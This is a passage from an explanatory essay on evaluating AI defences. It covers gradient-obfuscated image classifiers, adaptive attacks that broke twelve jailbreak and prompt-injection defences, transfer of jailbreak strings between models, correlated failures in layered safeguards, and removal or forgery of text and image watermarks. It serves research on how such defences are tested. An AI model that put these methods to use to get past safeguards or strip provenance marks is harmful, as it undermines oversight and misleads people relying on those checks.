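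Robust models are still somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models under AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. On CIFAR-10, the models classify 82–94% of unaltered pictures correctly and 27–64% of attacked ones. On ImageNet, where the attacks may change each picture only half as much, the ranges are 50–84% and 26–64%. No robust CIFAR-10 model was as accurate on unaltered pictures as an ordinary model with the same architecture, and where an exact match was available, the gap was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. Small networks do less well. For two established training methods, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports about 81% on unaltered pictures and 50% on attacked ones for CIFAR-10, and about 53% and 25% for a similar set with 100 labels.

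An attacker who can choose which picture to alter will therefore still easily find one that fools even the best of these models. Some theorems suggest that adversarial examples are unavoidable under certain assumptions, but the steady improvement shows that researchers had not reached any such limit in 2017.

These figures may also be somewhat too high, because AutoAttack does not adapt fully to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues tested four defences that AutoAttack's developers had also tested, and found that their own attacks succeeded completely against two on which AutoAttack succeeded only partly. The leaderboard reduces this risk by excluding defences that merely hinder gradient attacks.

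### A checklist that designers trusted too much

Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient:

1. Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks fail on some pictures even with no limit on the change.
4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
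5. Allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.

Each of these is a sign that the gradient attack isn't working properly. Sabre, for example, showed the third sign when it seemed to withstand changes large enough to turn any picture grey.

Designers began to claim that a defence's robustness was real if it showed none of the signs on the list. But a defence without those signs may still lack real robustness, and Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

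*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) provides a counterexample. The defence it examines adds random noise inside the network during both training and use, and its designers had reported that it passed all five checks. On pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, with changes of up to 4 steps, an adversarially trained network was 50.94% accurate under a standard attack without the noise and 60.60% accurate with it. But when the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 random samples, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. The same reversal occurred in all ten versions of the defence trained on this network.

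The counterexample's one weakness is that Popovic and colleagues did not report all five checks on their own networks and relied on the designers' paper for the claim that the defence passes the checklist. Their results do rule out the first sign, since the one-step attack was weaker than the repeated one. They recommend adding the averaging attack to the checklist, but accept that even the longer list would miss some cases.

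The original diagnosis still holds after this result, because hidden gradients again made a defence look better than it was. The designers' mistake was to treat a list of common signs of hidden gradients as a complete test for them.

### When a verdict on a class is justified

The strongest general conclusion in this record is that defences fail if they only hide the gradient. The broken defences shared this mechanism, and it explains why harmful inputs remained. Without a shared mechanism, it is hard to know how far a conclusion extends. Many of the broken defences used randomness, for example, but it would have been wrong to conclude after 2018 that randomness doesn't work, because randomised smoothing uses it to provide a guarantee. Noise in the broken defences mainly confused the attacker's search, while in smoothing it produces the vote on which the guarantee rests.

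The two kinds of defence can look very similar. Cohen and colleagues mention that Cao and Gong proposed a technique like smoothing in 2017, without a proof, and Tramèr and colleagues report that other researchers broke a defence from the same paper in 2018. Dismissing the whole approach then would have been a mistake, because a proof for smoothing followed within a year. That proof doesn't show that the earlier break was mistaken, because smoothing gives a useful guarantee only when one class wins the vote by a wide margin, and it guarantees very little when the underlying classifier handles noise badly.

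Judging a class of defences also requires attacks adapted to each member. If researchers use one fixed attack on everything, some defences may survive only because the attack doesn't suit them, as the dropout detector seemed to at first. Adapted attacks also help to explain why a defence looked robust. If an attack succeeds only after it gets round a particular obstacle, that obstacle was producing the apparent robustness.

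Finally, researchers have to look for members of the class that survive, and say which ones they left out. The 2018 survey included every defence at the conference that met its criteria, so the two that survived were as informative as the seven that failed. All seven hid the gradient, while the other two, which didn't, kept the accuracy their designers had claimed. But the survey deliberately excluded two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Its results therefore can't be generalised to all defences, because it left out the ones most likely to be exceptions.

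Even if a class of defences is known to fail, a new defence may not belong to it. If a designer announces 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the record of earlier defences that hid gradients is a good reason to suspect the test, especially if the new defence adds rounding or noise. To answer that suspicion, the designer needs to show how the defence removes harmful inputs and report its accuracy against an attack built to get round the rounding or noise.

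## From one language-model safeguard to the rest

Designers of language-model safeguards have also relied on weak tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and got past all of them. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks worked in more than 90% of test cases against most of the defences. Some untested safeguards resemble these twelve much more closely than others do, so the results don't show that language-model safeguards fail in general.

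### Twelve defences of four kinds

Nasr and colleagues chose defences that cover a wide range of techniques. The success rates below are shares of test cases. They come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

| Kind | How it works | Defences | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions remind the model of its task or tell it to refuse | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
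| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% or more |
| Filters | A separate model flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check looks for signs that injected instructions have taken over | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

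For each defence, the team picked the attack that seemed most likely to work. Usually a program proposed an input and used the defended system's response to revise its next attempt. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the team's search program attempted the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

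The clearest lesson is that fixed lists of attacks make poor tests. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for AI agents, the standard prompt injection never worked on the model GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so any defence would have got a perfect score. But the search program succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found a similar gap a year later. A fixed attack succeeded between 0% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the target, while an attacker model trained by trial and error could break frontier models, including some it had not trained against.

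But the twelve defences failed to varying degrees. The next table gives the search program's success rate on AgentDojo and the median number of queries it needed when it succeeded. The table omits Protect AI, for which the team excluded some scenarios.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (13 queries) | 75% (58) |
| Spotlighting | 99% (14) | 47% (73.5) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% (14) | 69% (38) |
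| PIGuard | 71% (46) | 49% (82) |
| PromptGuard | 94% (21) | 75% (45) |
| Model Armor | 90% (22) | 56% (76) |
| MELON | 89% (20) | 71% (110) |

The choice of model often mattered more than the defence. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any defence except PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Results for human attackers varied even more, with success rates against defended systems ranging from less than 0.1% to 43.7% of submissions, depending on the defence, the model and the task.

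Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works against an attacker with plenty of computing power, and deliberately did not study how much effort each break takes. They argue that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors isn't secure in the way good encryption is. They also expect that a larger budget would produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini. This is a reasonable way to test a claim of robustness, but it doesn't show how well each defence protects against attackers with less time or money.

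### What twelve out of twelve is worth

Suppose somebody publishes a thirteenth defence. A simple way to estimate the chance that it will fail is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If s out of n cases had a certain result, the probability that the next one will have it is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Twelve breaks in twelve attempts give 13/14, or about 93%.

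The rule assumes that attackers can break some unknown share p of all defences, and that before any tests, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the share is p, the chance of twelve breaks in a row is p¹², so high values of p become much more credible after the tests. The new average of p is

∫p¹³ dp / ∫p¹² dp = (1/14) / (1/13) = 13/14,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The same reasoning gives a probability of 13/(13 + k) that the next k defences will all fail. That is 50% for the next 13 and about 12% for the next 100, and it approaches zero as k grows. So even if we accept the rule's assumptions, twelve breaks make it likely that the next defence will fail but unlikely that the next hundred all will. Someone who already had a reason to think that every defence must fail, such as a theorem, could start with a different assumption about p and reach a higher figure,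 but their confidence would come mostly from that reason rather than from the twelve breaks.

The rule also treats the twelve as a random sample. If 20 of 40 published defences are weak, a team that can tell which ones look weak could break twelve out of twelve. The rule would then give the next defence a 93% chance of failing, although half of the 40 are sound.

Nasr and colleagues chose defences for variety rather than ease of attack, but they left out one important kind. In a "plan-then-execute" design, an agent decides which steps to take before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material can't add a step. The team skipped these designs, naming CaMeL and two others as examples, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the team's chosen scenarios. If we count those three as unbroken, attackers have broken 12 of 15 defences, and the rule gives 13/17,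 or about 76%.

That may be too generous to the defenders. Plan-then-execute designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. An attack might also still work when the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. But anyone who claims that all defences against prompt injection fail has to account for these designs. The twelve also didn't include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that may be another exception.

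The twelve results are also not independent. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all small classifiers that learned from a mixture of ordinary text and known attacks. If one of them fails on an unfamiliar attack, the others probably will too. In the extreme case where defences of the same kind always succeed or fail together, the twelve breaks count as only four observations, and the rule gives 5/6, or about 83%. If all twelve failed for a single reason, they count as one observation, and the rule gives 2/3.

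These lower figures apply to a defence that works in a new way. For a defence that shares the cause of the failures, the chance of a break is probably higher than 93%. It would be surprising if a fourth small classifier held up after being trained on much the same data as the three that failed. A break is better evidence of a wider problem when the defence lacks the suspected cause. For example, *Climbing the Hill* reports that SecOPD, a later defence whose designers trained a model specifically to resist adaptive prompt injections, was still vulnerable.

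### How far one break should change a belief

Laplace's rule predicts whether the next defence will fail, but a researcher may care more about whether the whole class is worth pursuing. Call a class sound if a careful designer could build a member that withstands the attackers in the threat model, and unsound if nobody could. Bayes' theorem says how a break should change the odds that the class is unsound:

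new odds = old odds × P(break | unsound) / P(break | sound).

People tend to forget the second probability. Even a sound class will have some badly built defences, and attackers will break those. The numbers in this table are illustrative and assume that the researcher starts out 50% confident that the class is unsound, and that attackers break 95% of the defences they try in an unsound class.

| Share of defences that attackers break in a sound class | Belief that the class is unsound after one break |
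|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 50% |

One broken safeguard is strong evidence against its class if sound classes rarely contain broken safeguards, but almost no evidence if they contain them nearly as often as unsound classes do.

The history of image classifiers suggests that a high share is often realistic, since weak early versions of both randomised smoothing and adversarial training failed. Nasr and colleagues compare Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign to the weak versions of adversarial training. The successful attacks on these three defences are therefore good evidence against training language models on attacks prepared in advance, but much weaker evidence against adversarial training in general.

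Several breaks can be stronger evidence than one. If attackers break 80% of the defences in a sound class, each independent break multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. Twelve independent breaks multiply the odds by about 7.9, which raises the researcher's belief from 50% to 89%. But if all twelve designers made the same mistake, the eleven later breaks add almost no evidence, and the researcher's belief stays near 54%, where the first break left it.

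Attacking a better-chosen target helps more than attacking more ordinary members of the class. Suppose experts agree that one member is unusually well built, so that attackers would have only a 20% chance of breaking it if the class were sound. Breaking that member raises the researcher's belief that the class is unsound from 50% to 83%, about as much as nine independent breaks of ordinary members would.

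### Whether an attack carries over to another model

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each target, so their results don't show whether a single attack would break many systems. Researchers study that by developing an attack on one model and trying it unchanged on another.

In an influential early paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for strings of apparently meaningless text that made a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. They developed the strings on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered.

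| Model | Plain request | With one string | With the best of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

It was surprising at the time that an attack developed on a small public model worked at all on a commercial one whose internals the attackers couldn't see. But the results varied widely. Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings worked best on the GPT models because Vicuna resembled those models, having been trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that too much optimisation could make a string less likely to work on other models, because it began to exploit peculiarities of the models used to develop it.

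Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the method on 13 open models, with a stricter judge and more varied requests. On average, strings made on Vicuna and Guanaco had no effect on several models whose developers had used human or AI preferences in safety training. Strings made on either the smaller or the larger version of Llama 2 didn't reliably work on the other. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI might have patched by then. They say their results contradict the belief that such strings work everywhere, but not the earlier measurements.

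The results also don't show that the resistant models were safe. Llama 2 resisted attack strings developed on other models, and its larger version mostly resisted even those developed on itself. But Llama 2 sometimes gave harmful answers when other researchers repeated a plain request 100 times.

Similarity between models explains some of this variation. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreaks on 313 requests with 20 open models. They counted two models as similar if, across 10,000 harmless prompts, the models' internal representations placed mostly the same prompts close together. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model usually worked on similar models too, and no very similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so dissimilarity did not guarantee protection.

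A correlation like this could have some other cause, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike and checked whether transfer increased. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to only harmless questions. In one case, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks then carried over from the imitator to the original more often, although the imitator had never seen the original answer a harmful request. This supports similarity as a cause. An attacker might therefore be able to build a useful practice copy of a closed model without asking the closed model anything suspicious.

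*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks written as text carry over between language models, but attacks that directly alter a model's internal values do not. Though this seems at first to contradict the result above, the two are compatible because two models can represent the same prompts as similar while using quite different internal numbers. A text attack can exploit that shared pattern, but a change to one model's numbers is meaningless in the other.

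Models may also share a gap in their safety training. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, found that models could respond differently to the same harmful request when it was translated, spread over several messages or otherwise changed in form. A shared gap would explain why some attacks work on many models. But they deliberately looked for attacks that transfer, so their examples can't show how common transfer is.

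Results on newer models are still inconsistent. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a mid-sized open model, and on average 20.8% of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did much better on several open models from other developers. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an image attack developed on a small open model. Adding the image raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers only from 24% to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes these results to the difference in size between the models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports high rates of transfer from one open model to closed frontier models. Among open models, its attacks transferred only partly, and those developed on smaller models often failed on the largest.

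Broad attack strategies may carry over between models better than exact wording. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once, but success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several families of models and on 21 of the 41 tasks. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on no closed model. These show that some attacks don't transfer, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because the organisers selected them from a much larger collection.

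If an attack fails on a second model, we learn only that this attack doesn't work there. Someone might still adapt it so that it does. The trained attacker in *Climbing the Hill*, for example, can write new attacks for new targets. If the attack does transfer, the two models probably share a weakness, and an untested model that closely resembles both is likely to have it too.

### Safeguards in layers

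Many companies surround a model with several safeguards and hope that each will catch what the others miss. Suppose a system has three filters that each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first filter, 10 of those get past the second, and 1 gets past the third, so the system misses 0.1%. But if all three miss the same 100 attacks, the system misses 10%, and the second and third filters add nothing. A designer who tests each filter separately will measure a 10% miss rate for each one in both cases.

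For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each filter misses 10%, this comes to 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such overlaps for checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that should have been blocked. Of the 560, 5.2% got past both judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairing one judge with a list of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4%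 expected from independent errors.

This suggests combining safeguards that work in different ways, but nobody in the experiment tried to defeat them. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of one set of actions, which were mostly of kinds the rules weren't designed for.

Layered safeguards are harder to assess because an input that defeats one layer may fail against another. Suppose a researcher defeats a filter with one prompt and a model's refusal training with another. The filter might block the second prompt and the model might refuse the first, so the researcher hasn't shown that anyone can get a harmful answer from the whole system. To show that, the researcher needs a single input or conversation that gets past every layer.

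In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) compared attacks on individual safeguards with attacks on the whole system. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, now an old and weakly protected model, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Without them, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. One safeguard, a large classifier, cut this to 3% by itself, and all seven together cut it to 2%.

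Because the classifier provided nearly all the protection, they also tested the other six layers without it. The best of the six let through 65% of attacks on its own. When they attacked each layer separately, all six failed on the same 47% of requests, so a designer might have expected the combined system to let through 47%. It let through 57%. Combining the layers therefore improved on the best single layer by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points that the separate tests suggested. Chance may account for some of the gap between 47% and 57%, because a request dropped out of the 47% if the attack happened to fail against even one of the six layers.

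The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. This would happen even if they shared no flaw, because Vicuna answers some harmful requests much more readily than others. Even with no safeguard, two separate runs of the attack succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Safeguards that work in quite different ways can therefore still have correlated failures if they protect the same model.

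How much a layer adds also depends on the attack. A filter that looked for improbable text blocked every prompt containing a meaningless string of the kind used in 2023, but none of 100 attacks written in fluent sentences. The large classifier, which had let through only 3% of attacks, let through 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to another method with a thirtieth of the search budget. A combined miss rate calculated from the first attack would have been badly wrong for the second.

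A second layer can also slow attackers down without stopping them. Nasr and colleagues put the PIGuard filter around Llama 3.3, and then around MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against prompt injection. The search program succeeded in 61% of scenarios against the first combination and 64% against the second, but the median number of queries it needed rose from 45 to 93.

Each extra layer can also block legitimate users. The seven safeguards around Vicuna refused 83% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with the 60% expected from tests of the separate layers. Some layers changed how the model responded, and the combined layers caused refusals that none had caused alone. The system also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a second set, chosen because models often refuse them by mistake.

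## What removing a watermark shows

A watermark can have several purposes, and an attack that defeats one may hardly affect another. The invented case of the marked essays involved two purposes, labelling text that people pass on unaltered and catching students who hide where their essays came from. A company may also want the mark to prove that a text came from its model, so that nobody can blame the model for something it didn't write. The filters around a chatbot, by contrast, all have one purpose, so an attack that gets a harmful answer past all of them defeats the system.

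*SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's image watermark, distinguishes two aims an attacker may have. Removal makes the detector miss a watermarked image, and forgery makes it flag an image that it should not attribute to the model.

### How the detector counts words

The favoured wordings in the invented example of 500 essays are a simplified form of a method proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret rule and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token and then turns the scores into probabilities as usual.

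With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the red word had a probability of 99.9%, the green word's probability rises only from 0.1% to about 0.7%. The model will therefore still nearly always write "Obama" after "Barack", whichever list the word is on, and the watermark builds up where several words are plausible.

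The detector needs the secret rule but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens, and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who doesn't know the rule will use about γT green tokens, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation around that number. In one example, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the passage has 36 tokens. An ordinary writer would use about 9 green tokens, but the marked passage has 28, so z = (28 − 9)/√6.75, or about 7.3. Chance would produce so many less than once in ten billion passages.

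Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested passages of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green. They flagged a passage if z was above 4. This threshold requires at least 129 green tokens and wrongly flags about three in 100,000 human passages. Watermarked passages had 159.5 green tokens on average (z ≈ 8.4), and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were ones where the model had few likely next tokens, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

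Small edits do little to weaken the watermark in a long text. Suppose that all 1,000 tokens of a text are green. Changing a token can turn it red and can also change the lists for the next token, so each edit can turn at most two tokens red. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn 400 red, but the remaining 600 green tokens still give a z-score of 6.3. An attacker who changes 200 tokens without knowing the lists would turn only about 200 red, which leaves a z-score of about 19.

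### Paraphrasing against length

A paraphrasing model changes most of the words at once. In this scheme, the mark survives only where the paraphrase keeps both a token and the one before it. Suppose 80% of the tokens in a marked text were green, and one in five of these pairs survives. The surviving tokens are still 80% green and the rest are 50% green, which makes 56% overall. In a text of 200 tokens, that is 112 green tokens and a z-score of 1.7, which is too low for the detector to flag the text.

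If the share of green tokens stays at 56%, though, the z-score grows with the square root of the length. The average text reaches a given z-score when

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²),

where ε is the excess of green tokens as a fraction of the expected number. Here the excess is 12%, so a z-score of 4 takes about 1,100 tokens, and even then about half of the texts would fall below it. A paraphraser who halves the excess makes the detector need four times as much text.

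In early 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues released Dipper, a paraphrasing model, and reported that its rewrites evaded detectors of AI text. The inventors of the green-list scheme had tested only weaker paraphrasing models. In June they responded with *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), a study of how much text detection needs. They had Dipper and GPT-3.5 rewrite watermarked passages, and measured how often their detector scored a watermarked text higher than an unmarked one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was more than 99.9% before paraphrasing. After paraphrasing, it was more than 85% with about 200 tokens, and more than 90% when the original passages had 600.

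The researchers also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite marked answers to remove the mark, and offered gift certificates for the best rewrites. The students were better at removing it than either model, but the detector could still recognise their rewrites once it had seen, on average, about 800 tokens (roughly 600 words). Its threshold was set to wrongly flag one human text in 100,000. The attackers knew that a mark was there but not how the scheme made its lists.

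This refutes the claim that a paraphrase always erases such a mark. But 800 tokens is an average, so some writers would escape detection at that length, and the result is much less reassuring for a social media post than for a long essay. Paraphrasing also weakens the mark more when the model had few choices of words to begin with. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) tested another design on two models that simply continue a text. They could detect the mark from 35 tokens even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. With a model trained to follow instructions, whose answers are more predictable, they could detect it in only about a quarter of responses, which were typically 100 tokens long.

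Later results look worse for the detector. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, cite a 2025 comparison in which one paraphrase by ChatGPT brought the detection rate of each of the ten schemes tested below 30%. The comparison also tested one attack on texts by two models, and the green-list detector found 85.8% of one model's texts and 33.4% of the other's. We therefore learn very little from a scheme's detection rate unless we also know the model and the length of the text.

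Tamim and Khan's own experiment produced a striking figure that supports only a narrow conclusion. They made 30 marked texts with each of three schemes and had a small open model paraphrase them. Among texts that had been detected before paraphrasing, every usable paraphrase escaped detection for two schemes, and 58 of 59 did for an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. But the detectors had caught only 9, 5 and 6 of the 30 texts before any attack. The 9 were for the green-list scheme at its usual threshold of 4, at which its inventors had detected 98.4%. The texts may have been short or predictable. Marks this weak are easy to push below a threshold, and the 100 failed detections for the green-list scheme all come from paraphrases of the same nine texts.

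In the essay *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) argues that text has little room for a mark because readers notice almost any change to a sentence, whereas a picture has plenty of detail that nobody notices. This reason could at least support a general claim, since it applies to text as a medium rather than to one product. But "always" covers different kinds of watermark. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) also describes marks in the choice of individual tokens as fragile, and reports an attack that removes nearly all of them. It adds that marks in the meaning of whole sentences can survive a paraphrase, though they require more computing when the model writes.

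The reliability study also tested the alternative from the essay example, a searchable record of everything the model writes. The record worked at least as well as the watermark on paraphrased text, but worse when someone had pasted a little AI text into a long human-written document.

### Marks in pictures

An attacker can also change the spare detail in pictures that Goedecke describes without anyone noticing. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied a mark that sets hidden plus and minus signs in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Cropping a picture slightly and resizing it was enough to flip about half of the signs. The detector could then read the signs no better than by random guessing, so it could no longer detect the mark, although the picture looked the same.

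Other attacks work on many kinds of watermark. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked nine schemes without knowing how they worked or being able to query a detector. They needed a public image generator, a graphics processor and a few seconds per picture. A faster version took half a second. Eight of the schemes hide a string of bits. For four of these eight, the table gives the average share of bits that the detector still read correctly after the attack. Guessing would get 50% right.

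| Scheme | After JPEG compression | After UnMarker, an earlier attack | After MarkNull |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGan | 98.6% | 87.8% | 59.8% |
| VINE | 99.7% | 98.6% | 64.9% |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.9% | 99.5% | 41.6% |
| PRC (the mark that cropping erased) | 95.8% | 91.5% | 51.2% |
| Average of all eight | 93.9% | 91.8% | 53.1% |

PRC survived compression, blurring and changes in contrast and brightness almost intact, so a designer who tested only those edits would have missed the one that erased it. UnMarker's developers presented it as universal, but it left most of these marks readable.

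The average of 53.1% also hides differences. If VINE's mark carried 100 bits, guessing would get 65 or more right less than twice in a thousand tries, so a detector that looked only for the presence of a mark might still find it. A very low figure can also leave the mark recoverable. In a test on video, one rival attack left only 17% of the bits correct, but Cao and colleagues point out that a defender could flip every bit and recover 83%.

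They also attacked SynthID-Image, the watermark Google uses on its own products. They made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, ran nine attacks on each, and asked Gemini whether it still found the mark. Eight of the attacks removed the mark from all 20 pictures, and the ninth never removed it. The true success rate of each of the eight is therefore probably above 86%. One of them badly damaged the pictures, but the best preserved their quality by automatic measures. This is strong evidence that people with modest skill and equipment can remove a widely used mark, though the test covered pictures from only one generator and relied on Gemini's answers.

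Removing a watermark can leave traces. Cao and colleagues built a detector that runs a picture through an image generator and measures how much the picture changes, because attacked pictures tend to change more. For one scheme, the detector caught more than 90% of attacked pictures with few false alarms. It did less well against the faster attack.

### Text marks in use

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. To settle a choice between words, the model uses the key and the previous few words instead of a random number. Unlike the green-list scheme, this doesn't favour any words. Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word.

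Outsiders have had little chance to check whether removal works, because the detector is in a private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Removal tools appeared within days of the announcement in August 2026, and more than 4,500 people starred one project on the code-sharing site GitHub. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that none of the tools' claims could be verified. Many of them strip hidden characters or metadata, but Claude's text mark uses neither. One developer admitted that the part of his tool meant to rewrite the text didn't work yet.

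People who want unmarked text may not need a removal tool. Anthropic warns that some older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes certain settings. In summer 2026, Search Engine Journal found that OpenAI listed its marks for images and audio but not for text.

### The music industry's challenge

The music industry had a similar problem in 2000, when people were sharing copied songs online. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record and electronics companies, planned to put inaudible watermarks in songs so that music players could detect the marks and block unauthorised copies. That September, SDMI published an open challenge to break four watermarks and two other technologies within about three weeks, for prizes of up to $10,000.

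For each watermark, participants got one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. Their task was to remove the mark from the second song. SDMI didn't describe how the marks worked, but it ran an online checker that tested participants' attempts. A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, compared the paired recordings to work out what each mark did to the sound. Based on the checker's responses, the team reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. It gave up its claim to the prize money so that it could publish.

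The four breaks alone would have shown only that four watermarks were weak. In its paper, the team also predicted that no public watermarking scheme meant to prevent copying would succeed, and its argument didn't depend on the four designs. A player needs a detector to look for a mark, so everyone who buys a player owns a detector, and somebody will take it apart and learn how the mark works. The team also argued that customers can copy anything they can hear. That argument is about the goal of preventing copying, so it would apply just as well to methods other than watermarks.

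In April 2001, the Recording Industry Association of America warned the team that publishing could expose it to legal action under US copyright law. The team withdrew its paper from a conference, went to court, and presented the paper in August. By then, SDMI had suspended its work after its members failed to agree on any of the technologies.

The argument depends on SDMI's purpose. Its marks had to stop determined copiers, and one person who removed the mark from a song could share it with everyone. A student who removes the mark from an essay affects only that essay. The detector for Claude's text also runs on Anthropic's computers, not in millions of homes, so attackers can't take it apart, though they may learn something if they can query it often enough. And SDMI's participants had marked and unmarked copies of the same song, while Cao and colleagues had no such pairs. *SynthID-Image*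 lists access to these pairs among the things that make an attack much easier.

### Forged marks

An attacker can forge a watermark by editing a text that already has one. In a marked text of 1,000 tokens, 800 of them green, the attacker might change ten words so that a safety instruction recommends the opposite. These edits remove at most 20 green tokens and leave a z-score of about 18, so the detector will still attribute the altered instruction to the model with high confidence.

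*DualGuard* (2025) tested this kind of forgery with several language models. On news articles, GPT-4.1's forgeries raised a score for harmful content from 32 to 99 out of 100, while its paraphrases slightly lowered it. Yet the forgeries and paraphrases overlapped with the originals about equally on one standard measure (57.5 and 57.9 out of 100). A detector that still finds the watermark after a paraphrase will therefore tend to find it after a forgery too.

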